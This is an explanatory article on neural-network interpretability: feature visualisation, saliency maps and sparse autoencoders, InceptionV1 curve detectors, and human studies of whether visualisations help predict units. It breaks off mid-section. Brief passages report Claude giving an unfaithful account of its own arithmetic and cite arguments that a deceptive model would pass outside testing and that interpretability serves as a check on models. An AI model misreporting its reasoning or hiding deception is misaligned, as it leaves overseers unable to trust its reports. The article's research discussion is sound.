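# Feature visualisation, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders: what they show about neural networks and where they mislead

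## What the three methods were meant to reveal

Feature visualisation, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders are methods for finding out what happens inside an artificial neural network. Feature visualisation produces a picture that makes one part of the network respond strongly. A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by how much it mattered to one output. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activity on a given input into a few entries from a long learned list, and researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept. All three methods belong to interpretability research, whose most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer networks piece by piece.

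### Units, weights and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps, called units or neurons. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and outputs a single number, its activation. In many networks a unit outputs zero whenever the sum is negative, a rule called ReLU. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its input. According to *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, image networks of the time typically had 10 to 30 layers. The first layer of an image network takes in pixels, and the last outputs a score for each possible label, such as "banana" or "fork". A language model takes in pieces of text, and its last layer scores every candidate for the next piece. If a layer has 512 units, its state on a given input is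 a list of 512 numbers, which can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions.

A network learns its weights through training, which starts from random values. For each of millions of examples, training measures the error in the network's output and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks it. The size and direction of each nudge come from the gradient, which measures how much the result of a calculation changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. Feature visualisation and the classic saliency map instead keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "banana" score by 0.03, the gradient at that pixel is 3.

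Training produces a file of weights with no comments to explain them. The network's scores may be right nearly all the time without showing why. Mordvintsev and his co-authors give the example of a fork, which needs a handle and some tines but can be any colour. High accuracy on photographs of forks does not show whether the network picked up the tines or something that tends to lie next to forks.

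### What each method was supposed to answer

The oldest of the questions is what a given unit responds to. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed to answer it by search. Keep the trained weights $\theta$ fixed, and look for the input $x$, of some fixed length $\rho$, that maximises the activation $h_{ij}$ of unit $i$ in layer $j$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

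The search starts from random noise, takes a small step along the gradient, rescales the image and repeats until the unit's activation stops growing. Each start could lead to a different image, because the activation of a unit deep in a network may have many separate peaks. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They concluded from this that displaying the pattern gives "a good characterization of what the unit does".

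Six years later, the Google post gave the best example of the method's appeal. The same kind of search, aimed at the label "dumbbell", produced pictures of dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. Perhaps no training photograph had shown a dumbbell without one. The pictures revealed a fault in what the network had learned, without anyone having to search the training photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, also argued for synthetic pictures over real photographs, because a photograph that activates a unit includes things that merely accompany the cause, whereas optimisation adds only what raises the activation. The article also warned that even a genuine picture can mislead by showing only one "facet" of what a unit responds to.

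Saliency maps start from a single decision and work back to the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to "rank the pixels" of an image by their influence on the score of a class. Their reasoning begins with a case where the answer is obvious. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient:

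$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map then shows, at each pixel, the largest absolute value of $w$ across the colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. The map measures which pixels need the least change to move the score the most. This differs from how much each pixel contributed to the score, because a pixel can contribute a great deal and still have a gradient near zero where the score has levelled off.

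Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object. They entered a public contest for locating objects, using boxes derived from the maps and a colour-based segmentation step. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which, unlike their method, was trained on location labels. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, but the contest could not show whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, approached the same question more bluntly, by covering parts of the image and watching the classifier's output. They wrote that without understanding how the networks work, building better models is "reduced to trial-and-error".

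Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because studying individual units had proved disappointing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that thousands of hours of study had persuaded them that the typical unit, or at least some other direction in a layer's activation space, is understandable. But they also described a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such units, called polysemantic, undermine attempts to interpret the connections between units, because if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

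The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "curve" or "legal text") than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer of two units can store three features if each feature is assigned an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. Projecting the layer's vector onto a feature's arrow, and counting negative results as zero, gives the reading for that feature. When one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two projections are −½, which count as zero, so all three readings are correct. When two features are present, each reads ½ instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as features rarely occur together, but neither unit corresponds to a single feature.

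If that is how networks store things, the remedy is to recover the arrows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training a sparse autoencoder penalises both reconstruction error and the sum of the activations $f_i(x)$, so that only a few of them are nonzero on any one input. Each dictionary entry is a latent. The papers mostly call it a "feature", which assumes that the entry matches something the network represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) focuses on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 units in a very small language model. It takes no position on whether models consist of such features or the features are just a convenient description after the fact.

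They also showed that superposition is not the only reason a unit may respond to more than one situation. Suppose a network has a single unit that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next word. If the unit fires in only one situation, the network predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the unit fires in two situations, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the unit that fires in two situations, even without superposition.

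Researchers still had high hopes for the method. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, who had arrived at the same approach independently, hoped for "greater model transparency and steerability" in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Anthropic announced the work by Bricken and colleagues in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. The company hoped eventually to "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside", and judged that the next main obstacle was no longer science but engineering.

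If the concept is known in advance, a linear probe can test whether it is active in a vector with much less work. To build one, researchers collect activations from, say, a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless requests, and fit one weight per unit so that the weighted sum is high for the harmful ones. The probe finds only what its labels describe, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and might find concepts that nobody thought to list. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes pick up correlations, which need not involve the variables that drive the model's behaviour.

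### Faithful and plausible explanations

All three methods produce something for a person to look at, and people are easily convinced. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

A sum is enough to show the gap. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens when its language model Claude adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, one pathway computes a rough estimate of the total while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When a user asks how it got there, Claude's written answer describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That answer is as plausible as an explanation can be, and it does not match the computation.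 (The evidence for the two pathways itself comes from interpretability tools, which by Anthropic's own account capture a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts.)

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor usefulness can establish that an explanation is faithful. To show why usefulness is not enough, they imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the heat map has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

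Better tests change something and watch for a response. One can erase the words or pixels that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes. Or one can run a sanity check, which alters something the explanation ought to depend on, such as the trained weights, and looks at whether the explanation alters too. For that, researchers need a number for how similar two explanations are, and a common choice is rank correlation. Order the pixels by score in each of two saliency maps, write $d$ for the difference between a pixel's two ranks, and with $n$ pixels and no ties compute

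$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. If the top two of four pixels trade places, the result is 0.8. Only the order counts, so a map that only gets brighter overall still scores 1.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as pass or fail. Every method would fail, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always depart from it on some input. They would rather know how faithful a method is, on which models and for which inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", with verdicts that can vary between tasks and models.

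### Two verdicts from the spring of 2025

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for optimism. He argued that generative models are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah, and that most worries about them stem from this. Testing from outside cannot rule out a deceptive model, because such a model would also behave well under questioning. Opacity also legally bars models from some uses, such as mortgage decisions, which lenders must be able to explain.

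Amodei thinks the record is encouraging. Early work on image networks found a unit that detects cars using input from wheel units in an earlier layer. Sparse autoencoders later found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and amplifying one of them made the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. Later work traced chains of features. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates a "Texas" feature before it answers "Austin". Amodei grants that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, most of them not yet found, and that a gap remains between these findings and practical value. As evidence that the gap can close, he cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.

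He would "bet strongly" that a reliable "MRI for AI" will exist within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He worries more that models may advance faster than the tools for interpreting them. He thinks each partial advance helps, and he wants developers to use interpretability as an independent check, like a doctor's scan or a held-out exam, and to hesitate before training models against it.

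Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied about a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published online by AI Frontiers on 15 May. They argue that the search for mechanisms misunderstands what kind of thing a network is, and that complex systems can be understood by studying their large-scale patterns. Meteorologists do not forecast by tracking molecules, few psychologists explain a person neuron by neuron, and drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next.

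Hendrycks and Hiscott's sharpest argument is that an advanced model is too large to be captured by an explanation a person can hold in mind. Its weights fill terabytes, and such an explanation fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could have been far smaller. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* records a general form of this worry, that faithful explanations grow along with the system until they are useless, and notes that persuasive replies exist. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the cases a summary leaves out will be the rare ones, which are often the dangerous ones. They doubt that a view without these exceptions is worth much, which is their clearest disagreement with Amodei, who counts a partial view as a gain in safety.

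They then write that, of the findings interpretability has produced over a decade and a half, "none have stood the test of time". Feature visualisation comes first on their list. They date it to 2015, six years after the work of Erhan and colleagues, and object that units often respond to several unrelated things and that the pictures, unless someone has picked out the good ones, tend to be too strange to match with any human concept. The list also includes saliency maps that barely changed when researchers overwrote layers of the network with random values, and sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind had made a lower priority that March. They would cut funding for interpretability research without ending it, and they favour representation engineering, Hendrycks's own line of work, which reads and adjusts patterns of activity across many units at once.

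## Drawing what a neuron responds to: InceptionV1

Feature visualisation comes first on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of failures, and the best evidence in its favour comes from a single network, InceptionV1. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Its main layers are named 3a to 5b, and researchers refer to a unit by layer and number, so 3b:379 is unit 379 of layer 3b. Each of these units is a channel, meaning one set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. A channel that responds to a curve in the top left corner also responds to the same curve at the bottom right, so a picture made for a channel in an early layer tends to repeat one motif across the whole frame.

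### From random noise to a picture

Erhan and colleagues constrained their search only by fixing the length of the input. Later versions mostly subtract a penalty instead. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the objective as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on the image $x$, and the penalty $R(x)$ grows as the image looks less natural. The search still climbs the gradient from an image $x_0$ of random pixels, but each step now takes the penalty into account as well:

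$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The two step sizes, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, set how much the activation counts against the penalty.

The choice of $a$ also affects the picture. For an output unit such as "hartebeest", one can maximise either the raw score or the probability, which the network computes by weighing that score against all the others. The raw score usually gives better-looking images, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image with a high hartebeest score is likely to have a high "impala" score too, since the two antelopes look alike, so the picture doesn't show what is particular to hartebeests. Maximising the probability should fix this, but the easiest way to raise it is often to lower the other scores.

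Without the penalty, the search finds images that strongly activate the unit but that people can't recognise. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search this way on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an older classifier. The resulting image looks like fine-grained noise, but CaffeNet labels it a bell pepper.

Part of the reason is that the search can adjust so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 of them. Each can add a tiny amount to the activation, and nothing in the bare objective favours an arrangement that a person would recognise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert identify another cause in the network's construction. Networks like InceptionV1 shrink the image as they process it, for instance by moving a window across it two pixels at a time. If the window is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to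 7. Pixel 3 falls into two windows and pixel 4 into only one, so pixel 3 tends to get a larger gradient. This creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search repeatedly adds to the image. The researchers say they do not fully understand the rest of the noise.

Erhan and colleagues had largely avoided this problem because their images were small and simple. When they moved from 12 by 12 pixel patches to 20 by 20, the search no longer settled on a single image, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the data were so easy.

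### How the remedies shape the picture

Mordvintsev and colleagues encountered the noise in 2015 when they tried to turn random pixels into an image of a banana. The search began to work when they required the image to have statistics like those of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Most later progress came from finding better ways to impose this requirement.

The crudest way to reduce noise is to penalise total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so fine stripes are penalised more than a single edge. Blurring the image slightly in every round has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such measures and got clearer pictures than earlier attempts. But blurring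 weakens real edges along with the noise, and if a unit responds to fine stripes in actual photographs, the picture of what it responds to will be too smooth.

Jitter shifts the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step, and often the image is also rotated or rescaled slightly. Suppose the unit responds to stripes one pixel wide. After a shift of one pixel, the light stripes lie where the dark ones were, so the gradient pushes each pixel in the opposite direction. Over many random shifts, these pushes cancel. An edge between two broad areas hardly changes when it moves by a pixel, so its pushes add up. Jitter therefore keeps patterns that excite the unit even when they move slightly.

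The main technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was to change what the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from gradual shading across the frame to stripes one pixel wide, and the search can adjust the strengths of the waves in place of the pixels. Write the strength of wave $k$ as $s_k z_k$, where $s_k$ is a fixed scale and $z_k$ is the number that the search adjusts. If $g_k$ is the gradient with respect to the strength, then the gradient with respect to $z_k$ is $s_k g_k$, and a step of size $\epsilon$ changes the strength by

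$$\Delta(s_k z_k) = \epsilon\, s_k^2\, g_k$$

If the scale is inversely proportional to the wave's frequency, a wave ten times finer grows a hundred times more slowly under plain gradient ascent. The objective still has the same peaks, but the search may end up on a different one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother images. Most of the article's pictures come from 2,560 steps of this kind, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and resizing of up to 5 per cent.

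The most lifelike pictures come from learned priors. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, published in 2016, a second network $G$ first learns to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search then adjusts the code $h$:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - R(h)\big)$$

The search can now reach only images that $G$ can draw. This removes the noise, but $G$ may also add details that the classifier doesn't detect. If the classifier detects only shiny green skin, $G$ may supply the rest of the pepper, because shiny green skin appeared on peppers in its training photographs. Nguyen and colleagues, who include the method's inventors, concede that it is unclear whether a given detail comes from the classifier or from the prior. As a check, they trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the pictures came out in the swapped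 colours. So the prior does not override something as basic as colour, though it might still affect how parts fit together.

Simpler remedies, such as blurring or total variation, don't settle how parts fit together either. The picture for "bell pepper" often shows several pieces of pepper scattered about. The network may have learned only local cues such as the skin, or it may be easier to add another patch of skin than to build a whole vegetable when the search changes one pixel at a time. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier got somewhat more coherent pictures by concentrating the changes near the centre of the image, or by starting from an average of training photographs. The shape of the pepper therefore depends partly on the method, and the picture alone can't show whether the network represents whole peppers.

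Testing a recipe on a known target shows what the recipe itself contributes. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) took a photograph of an alpine landscape and computed the 384 numbers that DINOv3, a recent vision model, uses to summarise it. Jensen then searched for an image with a matching summary, using jitter-like changes, total variation and an untrained network to produce the pixels. The result shows mountains, snow and a lake. But the generated images are more saturated than the originals, have more contrast, and misplace or duplicate objects. Jensen attributes much of this to the procedure and asks readers to correct for it mentally. For a unit inside InceptionV1, there is no original photograph for comparison, so readers have to guess at the correction.

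Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on explainable AI, objects to adjusting the method until the images become intelligible, because units do respond strongly to the fine patterns that the adjustments remove. The adjusted search looks only for the fairly natural image that excites a unit most. That restriction seems reasonable, since the classifier has to deal with photographs. How researchers chose among the adjustments is more worrying. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) write in *Don't trust your eyes* that successive priors improved the pictures' "intuitive appeal". In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that is progress in plausibility, which could happen without any gain in faithfulness.

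The pictures can still suggest things to test. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. This suggested that the network might report a bird when none was present. They confirmed it by editing the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch, after which the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

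### The curve detectors

The Circuits articles, a series that began in Distill in 2020, used the pictures in much this way. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a talk that year, Olah compares the pictures to variable names in a computer program, because a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409". The aim was now to reverse-engineer the network, with labels only as a starting point.

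The most thorough case in the series is that ten units in layer 3b really detect curves. Each unit's pictures show curves at a particular angle, and they still show curves when the search also rewards differences between the images. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) made this case in *Curve Detectors*, concentrating much of the work on unit 3b:379.

Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might take it for a clock detector. Cammarata therefore sampled images from the whole range of activations and sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded. He used four groups: curves at the correct angle, imperfect curves, curves at a clearly different angle, and images without a curve. Almost all the strong activations came from images with curves.

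Strong activations are rare, however. The unit fires in only 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and the weak cases include many images with no apparent curve. Cammarata and colleagues argued that each case should be weighted by the activation it produces. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for 10 per cent of cases and 50 for 0.5 per cent. The weak cases contribute 0.1 to its average activation and the strong ones 0.25, so the strong ones account for about 71 per cent of the total despite being twenty times rarer. Weighted this way, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of the output of 3b:379.

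The remaining 45 per cent is a lot. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to noisy images and labelling errors. The labelling was hard. After hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer be sure of faint curves. The team then traced which units in the previous layer had made 3b:379 fire and drew pictures of what those units respond to. These drawings showed faint curves in many images from the "no curve" group. But the team made the drawings with feature visualisation, so this part of the defence relies on the method it is meant to support.

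Artificial images don't have this weakness. The team drew curves with known angles and radii, and the best of them drove the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles excited the unit less than curves, and its response grew as the team gradually rounded an angle into an arc. When they rotated photographs of curves, one unit's response fell as the next one's rose, as expected if the units form a family. One flaw the drawings revealed was that barely visible changes in angle or radius sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

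The remaining evidence comes from the weights. Olah and colleagues looked at the connections from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Each pair of units is connected by a 5 by 5 grid of weights. When the two units detect curves at similar angles, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later unit fires when small pieces of curve line up into a longer one. When the angles are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. Units in later layers use the output of the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. Many smaller weights remain unexplained.

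If the researchers understood this algorithm, they should have been able to write it themselves. Olah reports a small Python program that fills in the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, ending in curve detectors, without any training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares these detectors with the originals on artificial curves and finds a similar response across a range of angles and radii. I think the hand-built network is the hardest evidence in the series to explain away, because a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to yield working curve detectors. The original units could still do something else as well, which a test with artificial curves would miss.

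Even these pictures contain short lines that have no agreed explanation. The lines run at right angles to the curve, an effect that Cammarata and colleagues call combing. Combing may reflect wheel spokes and clock markings in the training photographs, or it may be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors out of line detectors. Cammarata and colleagues list several explanations and favour none.

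### Selected examples and pictures without a name

Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly because artificial curves are easy to draw and because the units lie only a few layers from the pixels. They expected the work to take a week, and it took months. They respond to concerns about the time required by saying that they understood the basics at first glance, from the pictures and some photographs, and that other families of units are just as easy to grasp. That may be so, but one family that passed every test can't show how often a first glance is right. Unit 406 in layer 4a, for example, looks like a curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles, but photographs show that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side.

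The charge of cherry-picking has force here. In his slides, Olah estimates that his team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 units "quite well", with coverage of about 80 per cent in the early layers. If an article drew ten units at random from the whole network, the chance that all ten would be among the understood ones is 0.3 to the power of ten, or about six in a million. Ten clear examples in a row therefore reflect selection and reveal little about the typical unit. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* does show pictures for every unit from layer 3a to layer 5b. But the articles argue from chosen examples, and a search through thousands of units will turn up some that fit a plausible explanation by chance. The tests on the curve detectors answer this objection for those units, but it still applies to units that nobody tested in the same way.

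A picture can also be easy to name even when it wasn't made for a single unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made pictures for random mixtures of units and found that these often seemed interpretable, though less often than pictures for single units. (They note in the caption that they hand-picked the ones they printed.) An easily named picture for a unit is therefore fairly weak evidence that the network uses that unit to represent the thing in the picture.

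*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) extends such doubts to the field as a whole, arguing that it relies too much on intuitions built from individual examples and that this has in some cases caused "illusory progress". Olah and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that their work was too qualitative. They replied that the discovery of cells was also qualitative, and that claims about small circuits can be proved wrong, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In an example from Olah's slides, removing a unit that detects right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. Predicting the effect of such changes is a good test, but researchers have applied it to few of the thousands of labelled units.

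Some of the pictures that nobody could name only needed more study. One family of units puzzled the team until they noticed that its members respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Other units, like the one for cats and cars, respond to a real mixture. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in layer 4c whose signal the next layer spreads over several units that mostly detect dogs. No picture of a single unit in that next layer could isolate the car feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to show that at least some of the network's unreadable units help to represent readable features.

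The researchers who made these judgements about what is readable had all looked at thousands of pictures. Cammarata and colleagues themselves call reading the pictures "a bit of a skill", and Geirhos and colleagues note that people often struggle to make sense of them.

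## Do the pictures help people predict a neuron?

Researchers can test whether people can read feature visualisations by showing them the pictures for a unit and asking how it will respond to a new input. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to do this for units in the middle of a network. Earlier experiments had asked people to predict only a network's final decision.

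### Choosing between two photographs

Each trial was about one channel of InceptionV1. In the main design, participants saw nine reference images that excite the channel strongly and nine that it hardly responds to. Two new photographs, from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, appeared between the two sets, and participants chose the one they thought would excite the channel more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In some trials the reference images were synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In others they were photographs from ImageNet, the dataset used to train the network. Borowski and colleagues included these photographs as a simple baseline that the synthetic images ought to beat.

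Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. If we assume that people know the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$, which gives a $k$ of 64 per cent for synthetic images and 84 per cent for photographs. With photographs, people were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found a wider gap, with 72 per cent correct for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs.

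Participants who knew feature visualisation, or at least this kind of network, did no better than lay people. It also made little difference whether the channels were random or hand-picked for their clear pictures. Borowski and colleagues conclude that cherry-picking is a minor issue, but a non-significant difference among ten people is weak evidence for that. When the researchers looked at individual trials, they were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

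One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on real images, and that synthetic images were supposed to be better at isolating what a unit responds to because they aren't photographs. This is a fair reply about practical use, but people can choose correctly without knowing what excites the unit. Someone who mistook the curve detector 3b:379 for a clock detector would still choose correctly by picking the clock out of two new photographs.

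### Covering part of a photograph

Comments like these from reviewers and audiences led the group to a harder test. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) started with a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels over a different spot. One square is placed where it lowers the unit's activation most, and the other where it lowers it least. Participants chose the copy that still excites the unit more. If a participant thinks the unit detects clocks, that doesn't help much when one square covers the clock's rim and the other its hands.

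Five groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference image. The two lead authors also took the test under all five conditions, to estimate how well anyone could do.

| Reference images | Crowd workers, % correct | Two experts, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66 | 70 |
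| None | 60 | 62 |

The paper's abstract gives 68 per cent for synthetic images. Among the crowd workers, only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. That group beat chance because some squares obviously hide more than others. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives 63 per cent, and so does always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform patch. People who saw reference images of any kind therefore scored about four points higher than these simple rules.

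The ten-point lead that photographs had in the earlier experiment disappeared, which suggests that part of it came from people matching photographs to similar photographs. But the synthetic images did no better than the photographs, even on a test about causes. The test may be too coarse to show an advantage. A square of fixed size will often cover much of a dog's face along with its eye, so knowing that only the eye matters doesn't help. Accuracy also varied widely between units. People did well on a unit that apparently responds to yellow and black, but for most units they were at or just above chance.

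Neither experiment tests the evidence for the curve detectors, which took months to assemble. Participants in the occlusion test spent about seven seconds per trial on the synthetic images, so the experiments roughly measure how much the images help at a first glance. *Feature Visualization* had suggested looking at synthetic images and photographs together, but showing participants both in the mixed condition brought no improvement.

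The closest to a direct reply is *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced MACO. This method fixes the strengths of an image's waves at values typical of photographs, so the search can only shift the waves. The researchers repeated the occlusion test on three networks. MACO's pictures helped people, but pictures made with the older method made no significant difference compared with no pictures. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiment, reports that it had 174 participants and used units from the output layer. None of the four groups saw photographs, so the experiment shows an improvement on the older method but does not retest Borowski's comparison.

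In two user studies of a still newer method, *VITAL* (2025), people related the pictures to given labels or images and found them easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. That is a gain in recognisability, which doesn't necessarily make people better at predicting how a unit will respond.

### Larger and newer networks

InceptionV1 is a small, old network, and there were reasons to hope that its successors would be easier to interpret. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a bigger network has more units, so it might rely less on superposition. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the two-photograph test on nine networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from one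 million images to 400 million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time on every network. They did slightly worse on the most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), than on InceptionV1. Synthetic images helped less than photographs wherever the researchers tried both. Part of that gap may be due to the method for generating the synthetic images, which its inventors had tuned on InceptionV1, although the researchers readjusted its two most important settings for each network.

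They then made the test a little harder on two of the networks. The two test photographs had previously come from the very ends of the unit's range. Now the strong one came from the 99th percentile, which is still an unusually strong response, although about 10,000 photographs in a collection of a million would excite the unit more. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images and dropped sharply with photographs. The researchers checked whether the milder images belonged to a separate cluster of responses, which would have made the test unfair, but found a single smooth distribution. What people learn from the most extreme images is much less useful for predicting milder responses.

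Two papers on written descriptions of units explain why tests that use only extreme activations are so easy to pass. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) says that showing raters only the strongest images measures recall, the share of those images that fit the description. Suppose a unit responds only to dalmatians. The description "animal" fits all of its strongest images and so gets a perfect score, although most animals don't activate the unit. Asking people to choose between a dalmatian and a bridge wouldn't expose the mistake either. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) therefore has crowd workers judge inputs from the whole range of activations, and scores a description by how well their judgements correlate with those activations.

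### Scoring 70 million units without people

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 with people would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and whose ratings its makers had fitted to human judgements. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a test photograph $q$ and a set of reference images $E$. Write $E^+$ for the strongly exciting references and $E^-$ for the weak ones, and compute how much closer the photograph is to the strong set:

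$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

The probability of choosing correctly between the strong photograph $q^+$ and the weak one $q^-$ is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

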